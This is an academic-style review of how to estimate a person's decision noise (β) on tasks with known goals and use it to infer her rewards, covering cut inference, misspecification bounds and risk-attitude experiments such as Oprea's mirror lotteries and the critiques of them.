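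Plummer (2014), in *Cuts in Bayesian graphical models*, identifies this as a general drawback of plugging a first estimate into a second analysis, and recommends multiple imputation. The observer draws many plausible values of β from the calibration results, infers the reward with each one, and combines the answers. The observer would infer that A is 3.6 points better than B if β is 0.55, and 1.4 points better if β is 1.45, so the combined answer covers a wide range.

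### Stopping the second stage from revising the first

Multiple imputation carries uncertainty forward from calibration to the reward. In an ordinary Bayesian analysis, information also flows back, and choices about the unknown reward change the estimate of β. Cut inference blocks that second flow. The two methods give different probabilities to each combination of β and r:

ordinary: P(β | D₁, D₂) × P(r | β, D₂)

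cut: P(β | D₁) × P(r | β, D₂)

In the route example, suppose the observer fixes the length weight at 1 and has 100 calibration choices, each with a known difference of 1 unit. The person gets 88 right, which implies a β of about 2. If the observer pools these with 100 route choices, β falls to about 1.45. The model then predicts 81% for both tasks, which is too low for the calibration task and too high for the routes. With 10,000 route choices, β falls to 1.05 and the calibration data have little effect. With a cut, the estimate stays near 2 no matter how many routes the person chooses, and the misfit remains visible.

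The difference can be large in practice. Plummer reanalysed data from 13 countries on cervical cancer and human papillomavirus, the infection that causes it. Surveys measured how common the infection was, and cancer registries counted cases. The surveys were straightforward, but the formula linking infection to cancer was speculative. In the ordinary analysis, the cancer counts also changed the estimates of infection, and the estimated strength of the link barely overlapped with the one from cut inference. Nearly all the uncertainty in the cut estimate came from the surveys, so treating the infection rates as exact would have made the result look far too precise.

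Plummer also warns that the cut function built into OpenBUGS, a widely used program, gave different answers with each of three sampling methods, although each seemed to have converged. Multiple imputation avoids this problem and is easy to do when the first stage produces only one number.

A cut throws away useful evidence when the model is right. If the scale of the reward is known, a thousand choices about the unknown reward can give a much better estimate of β than 25 calibration choices. *Semi-Modular Inference* (2020) offers a compromise, which it calls tempering, that reduces the second data set's influence on the first stage. If each of the 100 route choices counts as a tenth of a choice when estimating β, the estimate is about 1.9.

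Jacob and colleagues propose choosing between the approaches by how well they predict. The observer would first pick the estimate of β that best predicts the calibration choices, then keep it while comparing ways to predict the other choices. But they warn that the approach that predicts best may not be the best for learning a parameter, because the same parameter may mean different things in the two parts of a model. Here β describes a person's carelessness on the known-goal tasks, but on the routes it also covers her liking for quiet. An observer who only wants to predict which route she will take should use 1.05, while one who wants to know how careless she is should use 2. More data need not remove the difference. *Asymptotics of cut distributions and robust modular inference using Posterior Bootstrap* (2021) explains that cut and ordinary estimates can converge to different values.

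### Joint estimation without known goals

Joint methods need another way to separate β from the reward. *Relatively Rational* (Yamagata, Oberkofler and colleagues, 2024) uses several people who share the same reward function. If one person prefers A to B 88% of the time and another does so 73% of the time, their log odds are about 2 and 1. The difference in reward is the same for both, so the first person's β must be about twice the second's. This requires no calibration, but it gives only the ratio of their βs, and only if both people care equally about the difference between A and B.

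Virk and colleagues instead assume the overall size of the reward. They prove that an observer of a competitive game can then recover both the reward and the players' noise, with errors that roughly halve each time the amount of data quadruples. Ghosal and colleagues mention an alternative to calibration, which is to fit β while the reward is unknown. This would work by averaging over the possible reward functions.

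Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, estimate how much a person values different amounts of money together with the size of her errors. They set the value of nothing at 0 and the value of the largest prize at 1, so the difference in value between the options is known for some questions. A 60% chance of the largest prize is worth 0.6 and a 40% chance is worth 0.4, whatever she thinks of risk. If she picks the better chance 73% of the time, her log odds of picking it are 1, and dividing by the 0.2 difference in value gives β = 5.

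Suppose the largest prize is $100, and 62% of the time she prefers a certain $50 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. Her log odds of choosing the $50 are about 0.5, so it is worth 0.5/5 = 0.1 more than the gamble, which makes its value 0.6. The first question works as a calibration task, although nobody has given her a goal. It relies on the same property of lotteries as Filan's suggestion of paying people in tickets, and fails in the same way if she misjudges probabilities. The method also assumes she is equally careful with both questions.

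In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) estimate a β for each worker and a reward for each item from a large set of comparisons. β ranges from 1 for a reliable worker, through 0 for one who guesses, to −1 for one who reverses the answers. The method fixes the scale by giving the rewards an average of 0 and a typical size of 1. The sign remains undetermined, because flipping the sign of every reward and every β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The observer still has to make an assumption, such as that most workers try to answer correctly, which a few questions with known answers could confirm.

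Their results include the closest thing to a comparison with calibration. CrowdBT, one of the methods they tested, needs questions with known answers to make its first estimates of reliability, which it then revises together with the rewards. The table shows how often each method put a pair of items in the right order. One dataset has 250,249 judgements of which of two faces is older, and the other has 11,763 judgements of which of two passages is harder to read.

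| Method | Faces (% correct) | Passages (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes equally reliable workers | 79.01 | 68.04 |
| CrowdBT | 79.17 | 70.02 |
| Shejole and colleagues' method | 79.21 | 69.59 |

The two methods that estimate reliability differ by less than half a percentage point, and each does better in one comparison. This is weak evidence about the value of calibration, because CrowdBT also uses a different formula for errors and does not hold its first estimates fixed. The researchers who collected the face judgements had also removed workers who failed on pairs with large age gaps, so even the method that needs no known answers benefited from known answers on that dataset.

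When Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers to the face data, making up as many as 44% of all workers, the methods that estimate reliability kept most of their accuracy, while those that don't did much worse. But in simulations with few comparisons per worker or item, estimating reliability helped less because there was too little data to fit the extra parameters. Known answers might be most useful in such cases, though the simulations did not test this.

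Joint estimation can also include several kinds of error at once. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) did this in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, using language models playing three games about shared resources. They estimated how much each model cared about its own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. They also estimated how heavily it discounted the future, how often it planned only one step ahead, and how often it repeated its last action or chose at random. Their full method predicted new choices better than restricted versions or one that assumed optimal planning.

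The researchers had given the models 24 versions of written instructions on what to prioritise, so they could compare the inferred priorities with the assigned ones. The two broadly matched, but how closely depended on the priority, the game and the model. Assigned goals can therefore help check a joint estimate as well as calibrate a two-stage one. A mismatch is still hard to interpret, since the language model may not have followed its instructions or the observer may have misread its behaviour.

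### From errors about people to errors about rewards

Any estimate of human error will be somewhat wrong. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how much less accurate this makes the inferred reward.

Their worst case concerns continuous actions, such as steering angles. They show that for any model and any set of demonstrations, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose reward function the observer gets badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. The error doesn't come from unlucky data, because each demonstrated action is the one this person was most likely to take.

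The proof changes the person's assumed behaviour only at the exact actions in the data. If she steered at 12.3 degrees, the proof assumes she was unusually likely to choose 12.3 but not 12.2 or 12.4. The affected range of angles can be so narrow that her overall behaviour hardly changes, yet the likelihood of the recorded data changes greatly. Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely to exist.

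They also prove a more reassuring result:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

The divergence measures how far the model's choice probabilities are from the person's in the situations she encounters, given her true reward function. It is zero if the model is exactly right. The number c describes how strongly her choices depend on the reward. If changing the reward would hardly change her choices, c is close to zero and the limit is too high to be useful. Since the limit applies to the squared error, halving the divergence lowers the limit on the error itself by only about 30%.

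The result requires that if raising some reward makes an action less attractive, raising that reward further does not make the action attractive again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates this requirement.

They show that, for a short-sighted person, the divergence is at most proportional to the gap between her discount factor and the one the observer assumes. But this limit can be very loose. With five possible actions, a maximum reward of 1, an assumed discount factor of 0.9 and a true one of 0.8, the limit is 50. A model with that divergence would typically give her actual choices less than a billionth of their true probability, so the limit rules out almost nothing. The limit is still useful because it falls to zero as the observer's estimate improves.

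This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's proof that even a tiny error about discounting can make the inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one, because Hong and colleagues assume that behaviour determines the reward uniquely. That assumption excludes potential shaping, which Skalse and Abate's worst case relies on.

In simulations, the error in the inferred reward shrank as the model of the person improved. Hong and colleagues also collected flights from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, and the observer had to infer where the pad was. People often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed near-perfect flying would look for the pad in the wrong place.

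The researchers trained a program to imitate the ten people and used it as the demonstrator. They then moved the observer's model step by step from near-perfect flying towards the imitation, and the inferred position became more accurate. This is encouraging, but the observer's model was moving towards the same program that produced the behaviour, and a real observer has no such target. A model of ten people combined also may not describe any one of them.

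The bound also helps explain why matching someone's choices is not enough to infer her reward function. The bound depends on how well the model describes her choices given her true reward function, whereas joint estimation can return any combination of reward and error that fits those choices. An observer can measure the divergence directly only where the true reward function is known, and has to assume that the model is about as accurate elsewhere.

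## Whether an estimate from one task holds on another

Four things can change between calibration and use. The reward can change while the task stays the same, as when the coloured squares in a grid are worth different points. The task can also change. The person can become more practised or more tired over time. And she can switch from a goal that an experimenter assigned to one of her own. An observer trying to infer what someone wants will often face all four changes together.

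The experiments described so far have mostly tested the first two. Ghosal and colleagues changed only the points for each colour, the drivers in the MIND MELD study moved to a harder route with the same wheel, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues moved people from one grid game to another. In all three, the experimenters chose the goal. Even within the same task, an estimate may not hold for a new reward, since the β that best fitted Ghosal and colleagues' simulated optimists varied with the reward function.

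### Aiming under new penalties

Some of the clearest evidence for transfer comes from experiments on pointing at a screen. Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy (2003) had people touch a target within a short time limit, so their fingers often missed the point they aimed at. Touching the target earned a reward, and touching a region next to it brought a penalty. The researchers measured the scatter of each person's touches and used it to predict where that person should aim as the penalty changed. People shifted their aim away from the penalty region broadly as predicted.

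A simplified version shows how one measurement can serve for many rewards. Suppose the target is a vertical strip of width w, and touching anywhere to its left loses points. If her touches scatter around her aim with a standard deviation of s, she should aim to the right of the strip's centre by

shift = (s² / w) × log(1 + loss / gain)

If her scatter s is 4 mm and the strip is 16 mm wide, she should aim 0.7 mm to the right when the loss equals the gain, and 1.8 mm when the loss is five times the gain. The penalty changes the last term but not s, so an experimenter can measure s once and predict her aim under any penalty.

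An observer who doesn't know how much she minds touching the left side could also use the formula to infer it from where she aims. If she aims 1.8 mm to the right with a scatter of 4 mm, the formula implies that she minds touching the left side five times as much as she likes hitting the strip. An observer who wrongly assumed a scatter of 3 mm would conclude that she minds it 23 times as much.

This case is favourable for transfer because scatter depends largely on how precisely someone can move in the time allowed, which a new penalty need not affect. But β also covers carelessness, effort and misunderstanding, all of which higher stakes can change. The researchers stated every penalty and predicted behaviour from it, so they did not test whether one could infer an unknown dislike from the same measurement.

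### Moving to a new task

How well an estimate holds on a new task depends on the choice of model as well as the person. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) fitted models to data from one domain, such as a particular group of people or class of lotteries, and measured how well they predicted data from another. The models predicted certainty equivalents, the sure amounts that people value as much as a lottery. Black-box algorithms predicted better than standard economic models within a domain, but the economic models predicted better in new ones.

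This favours simple error models over flexible ones when the task will change. A network like the one Shah and colleagues trained can learn patterns specific to the calibration tasks, while a model with a few parameters is less able to. But a new domain can also involve different people, so the result is little evidence of whether one person's parameters stay the same across tasks.

Andrews and colleagues also show how to estimate a range for the error to expect in a new domain. The range is reliable only if the new domain resembles a random draw from the same pool as the old ones. Suppose an experimenter has measured the transfer error on 19 known-goal tasks and draws a twentieth from the same pool. The twentieth error has a 5% chance of being the largest. This guarantee doesn't extend to a person's own goals, because all 19 tasks came from a pool of tasks with assigned goals.

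Studies that test the same people on several tasks have found less stability. Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022), in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, had 291 people aged 8 to 30 complete three learning tasks in one session. People who chose erratically on one task tended to do so on the others, so decision noise, which is high when β is low, carried over in part, though less than the maximum the researchers' methods could have detected. They found no evidence that learning rates carried over.

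A learning rate is the fraction of the gap between an estimate and a new result that someone closes when updating the estimate. Someone who expects 10 points, receives 20 and then expects 13 has a learning rate of 0.3. A high rate is sensible when the rewards keep changing, and a low one when they are stable but noisy. Someone who adapts well will therefore have different learning rates on different tasks, and an observer who applies the rate from one task to another will mistake good judgement for error. A 2022 meta-analysis, *Reinforcement Learning in Patients With Mood and Anxiety Disorders vs Control Individuals*, found that all the parameters it examined varied from study to study. It also cites evidence that the same person's parameters may change over time.

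Pedroni and colleagues (2017) found similar instability in attitudes to risk. They measured 1,507 people with six common methods, which gave different results for how much risk people would take and who would take more. The parameters of a standard model of risky choice were also inconsistent across methods. This was partly because people used different strategies with different methods. The parameters partly reflect preferences, so they don't measure error alone, but an observer who assumed that estimates from one method held for another would still have been wrong.

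### Real change and poor measurement

Two estimates can disagree even when the person has not changed, because each contains measurement error. Psychologists describe the effect with a standard formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first estimate × reliability of second)

Reliability is the share of the variance in people's estimates that comes from real differences between them. Suppose people's true values of β have a standard deviation of 0.45 around an average of 1. As calculated earlier, an estimate from 25 choices between options one point apart has a standard error of about 0.45. Half the variance in such estimates is noise, so their reliability is 0.5. Even if each person's β were the same on both tasks, estimates from the two tasks would correlate at only about 0.5. With 100 choices on each task, they would correlate at about 0.8.

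An experimenter can measure how reliable an estimate is by giving people the same task twice. If estimates from two different tasks disagree more than unreliability alone can explain, people's behaviour has changed between the tasks.

Two-stage estimation needs the value of β, not only its rank, so a high correlation between tasks is not enough. Suppose three people have βs of 1, 2 and 3 during calibration, and 0.5, 1 and 1.5 afterwards. The correlation is perfect, but an observer who uses the calibration values will infer half the true difference in reward for each person. A low correlation can be harmless if people barely differ. Their estimates will be in a nearly random order on each task, but the group's average may still work well for everyone.

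### Taking the risk out of a lottery

The hardest step to test is applying an estimate from a task with an assigned goal to one where a person pursues her own goal, because nobody can look up what she wants. Lotteries offer a partial way around this. The right price for a lottery depends on how much someone dislikes risk, but an experimenter can create a version with a known right price by removing the risk and keeping the display the same.

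Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, showed people sets of 100 boxes containing money. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 each and 10 held nothing. When the set was a lottery, a participant received the contents of one box drawn at random. When it was a "mirror", she received the average of all 100 boxes, a certain $22.50. To measure how much she valued a set, Oprea had her choose between it and sure amounts that rose in $1 steps. In the main experiment, 184 people valued 12 lotteries and the 12 matching mirrors.

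People paid less than the average payout for a lottery with a 90% chance of $25, and more than the average payout for one with a 10% chance. The pattern reversed for losses. Economists usually explain this by probability weighting, but the same pattern appeared in the mirrors, which involve no probabilities. Across the tasks, the pattern was about 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more than gains, was about 80% as strong. People with larger distortions in mirrors also tended to have larger distortions in lotteries, with a correlation of 0.62.

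If these results hold, mirrors could serve as a calibration phase for measuring attitudes to risk. Suppose someone values the 90-box mirror, which pays $22.50 for certain, at $18 and the matching lottery at $17. From the lottery alone, we would infer that she would give up $5.50 to avoid the risk. But she also undervalued the mirror by $4.50, which must be an error because the mirror carries no risk. Subtracting that error leaves only $1 to attribute to her dislike of risk.

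Oprea also repeated the experiment with the pricing procedure that Cason and Plott had found people misunderstood. Switching procedures changed the valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did. An experimenter who measures people's errors with one procedure and infers their preferences with another could therefore introduce more error by changing the procedure than by changing the goal.

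### Did people know there was no risk?

In early 2025, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues argued in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment* that a confusing experiment had caused the similarity. Three quarters of the participants had made at least one mistake on questions about how the boxes paid. The rest mostly valued mirrors correctly and lotteries in the usual distorted way.

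Simonsohn reported on the blog Data Colada that about 21% of Oprea's participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing 10% of $25 above 90% of it, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. Careless answers can also look like probability weighting. Suppose a third of participants pick a value at random between $0 and $25, while the rest answer correctly. The average value will be about $5.80 for a mirror worth $2.50 and about $19.20 for one worth $22.50, so people will seem to overvalue the first and undervalue the second. Participants who answer carelessly in both halves of the experiment also help create a correlation between the halves.

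Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, pointed out that the critics had looked at medians. Among people who made no mistakes on the questions, average valuations of mirrors were still distorted in the same direction as before, and the correlation with lotteries was about as strong. The questions were also meant to teach people the rules. The rate of mistakes about mirrors fell by more than half from the first question to the last, which suggests that most people understood the rules before they began.

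Both sides can be right about the numbers. If six people in ten value a $2.50 mirror correctly and the other four say $7.50, the median is $2.50 and the average is $4.50. But the higher average doesn't settle the argument, because careless answers would also raise it. Even among people who made no mistakes on the questions, 12.4% gave incoherent valuations.

Offering a choice between two options can reduce this problem, since random answers then push the results towards an even split. The evidence from such choices conflicts. Oprea reports that Vieider found people treated mirrors and lotteries almost identically, while Data Colada reports that Wu found large differences.

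In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation more directly by asking people what they thought they were choosing. In their main experiment, 999 people made 20 choices each. Some choices were between a sure amount and a chance of winning $30. The matching riskless choices replaced the chance with a fixed sum written as a formula, such as 0.8 × $30. The sure amount was $1 above the other option's average value half the time and $1 below it otherwise, so someone who cared only about the average would choose the sure amount 50% of the time.

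Before each choice, some participants filled in a table showing what every ticket in each option would pay. Others did so only after making all their choices. A later experiment with 1,200 people used a display like Oprea's.

| Participants or choices | Chose the sure amount over a risky option (%) | Chose it over a riskless formula or mirror (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Filled in tables afterwards | 76 | 64 |
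| Filled in tables before each choice | 74 | 55 |
| Table wrongly showed a risk | – | 71 |
| Table correctly showed no risk | – | 53 |
| Display like Oprea's | 78 | 60 |
| Same display, with reminders that there was no risk | 76 | 53 |
| Same display, no mistakes on questions about the rules | 81 | 49 |

Once people understood that the riskless choices carried no risk, their bias towards the sure amount almost disappeared in those choices but remained in the risky ones. Most of the bias in the known-goal task therefore seems to have come from people applying their dislike of risk to choices that had none.

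If the same thing happened with the mirrors, calibration could remove the preference it was supposed to reveal. The woman who valued the mirror at $18 may have taken it for a lottery. In that case, the $4.50 reflects her dislike of risk rather than an error in valuing boxes, and subtracting it makes her look almost indifferent to risk.

The correlation between the two kinds of task was also much weaker than Oprea's 0.62. When the same person faced both versions of a choice, picking the option with the higher average in one version had a correlation of 0.15 with picking it in the other. The correlation fell to 0.08 when people filled in the tables first. Comparing these figures with Oprea's overstates the difference, because they are based on single choices, which are noisy, while Oprea used each person's average over many valuations. They are still a poor basis for correcting an individual's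 choices.

Participants also reported thinking differently about the two kinds of task. In an experiment with prominent reminders that the riskless choices had no risk, 82% said they had made calculations for those choices, compared with 48% for the risky ones. Some of the remaining errors seem to have come from the calculations. Even after working out what each option paid, people sometimes avoided the one that had required calculation, perhaps because they didn't trust their arithmetic. An observer should not expect that error in a task that needs no arithmetic.

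Carelessness is still a real error, and calibration can help identify people who are prone to it, but the correction depends on how the experimenter asks the question. Careless answers on a list of prices make small chances look too attractive, while careless choices between two options only make preferences look weaker. Oprea never claimed that mistakes about mirrors measure the size of mistakes about lotteries. For example, telling people the average value of the boxes should reduce their mistakes about mirrors much more than it changes their valuations of lotteries. So even if the correlation holds, a person's mirror valuations can indicate whether she is likely to distort lotteries, but they don't give the dollar amount to subtract from her lottery valuations.

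### People who are still learning

Practice can make an accurate calibration out of date. If someone becomes more careful and her β rises from 1 during calibration to 1.5 a week later, an observer who still assumes 1 will overestimate every difference in reward by half. The uncoached drivers who repeated MIND MELD's calibration drives hardly changed, but that was within one session.

A person may also be learning what she wants. Experimenters tell people the reward function in known-goal tasks, so this learning need not occur there. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study such learning mathematically in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. One of their examples is a recommendation system for someone who is still finding out which films she likes.

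They first assume only that her average loss, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. An observer can then learn which option is best but may never learn how much better it is. If she picks the same film every evening, she may love it and dislike the others, or she may like them all equally.

An observer can learn more if the person makes Boltzmann-rational choices based on her current estimate of each reward, and those estimates approach the true values. The observer divides the log odds of her choices so far by β. Her early choices bias the result, but they matter less as later ones accumulate. Suppose β is 1 and A is 2 points better than the other option. For her first 50 choices, she thinks A is only 1 point better and picks it 73% of the time. After that, she knows the true difference and picks A 88% of the time. The observer estimates the difference at about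 1.4 points after 100 choices and 1.9 after 1,000.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a limit on the total error in such estimates. If the person learns at a typical rate and keeps trying every option often enough, the average error shrinks to zero as she makes more choices. But the proof assumes that β is known and constant, so it covers someone who is discovering her tastes but not someone who is becoming more careful. The researchers report no tests with people.

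In the example, the observer could also discard the first 50 choices if there were a way to tell when she had stopped learning. During calibration, the experimenter can tell by seeing when her score stops improving. But when she pursues her own goals, more consistent choices could mean that she has learned what she likes, that she is making fewer mistakes, or that she now cares more about the difference between the options.

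### A direct test of transfer

A study could separate the four changes by using the same objects when people pursue assigned goals and when they pursue their own goals. In a calibration phase, participants would choose between delivery routes with earnings and tolls stated in dollars until their scores leveled off. The experimenter would then estimate each person's β per dollar and hold it fixed.

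Participants then choose between baskets of snacks and sums of money. In one version, the experimenter promises to buy back every snack at a stated price, so a basket is worth a known amount regardless of the participant's tastes. This is the second known-goal task, and the program that infers rewards is not given the prices. In the other version, participants keep the snacks, so a basket's value depends on their tastes. The experimenter carries out one choice, drawn at random. All participants return two weeks later and repeat all the tasks.

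| Comparison | What changes |
|---|---|
| Snacks before and after new buy-back prices | The reward |
| Delivery routes and snacks with buy-back prices | The task |
| First and second visits | Time |
| Snacks to sell back and snacks to keep | Whose goal it is |

The experimenter can measure β for snacks that people keep by varying the money offered as the alternative. Suppose a basket is worth $5 to someone. If her β is 1 per dollar, she takes the basket over $4 in 73% of choices, over $5 in 50% and over $6 in 27%. If her β is 0.5 per dollar, the shares are 62%, 50% and 38%. The amount at which she takes the basket half the time is what it is worth to her, and how sharply her choices change around that amount shows her β. This assumes that an extra dollar is worth about the same to her throughout that range.

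The program receives only the choices at $4 and uses the β from the delivery routes to infer what the basket is worth. If that β is 1 but her β for snacks is 0.5, she will take the basket 62% of the time, and the program will infer a value of $4.50 instead of $5. The experimenter can compare this with the value estimated from the full range of prices, which the program did not receive.

The snacks with buy-back prices are the held-out check. If the program misjudges their value too, the calibration has failed on a new task, and the experimenter can't attribute the error to people's own goals. If it values those snacks correctly but misjudges the ones people keep, the change of goal is the likely cause. Bernheim and colleagues' results suggest that people may forget the buy-back prices and choose what they would like to eat. The experimenter could therefore ask half of the participants to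 state what each basket will pay before they choose. The experimenter could also check whether people who love chocolate overvalue chocolate that they have to sell back.

The program should also have to outperform simpler methods, such as using the group's average β for everyone. If each person's own β leads to no better inferences than the average, there is little reason to calibrate individuals. In the earlier example, with 200 participants and 100 choices per task, a perfectly stable β would give a correlation between tasks of about 0.8, plus or minus about 0.05. A correlation of 0.5 would then be good evidence that β really changes between tasks.

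β would not have to stay the same for calibration to be useful. If nearly everyone's β for snacks they keep were 60% of their β for snacks they sell back, an observer could multiply the calibrated value by 0.6. If the ratio varied widely from person to person, the observer would have to measure each person's β on choices that serve her own goals.
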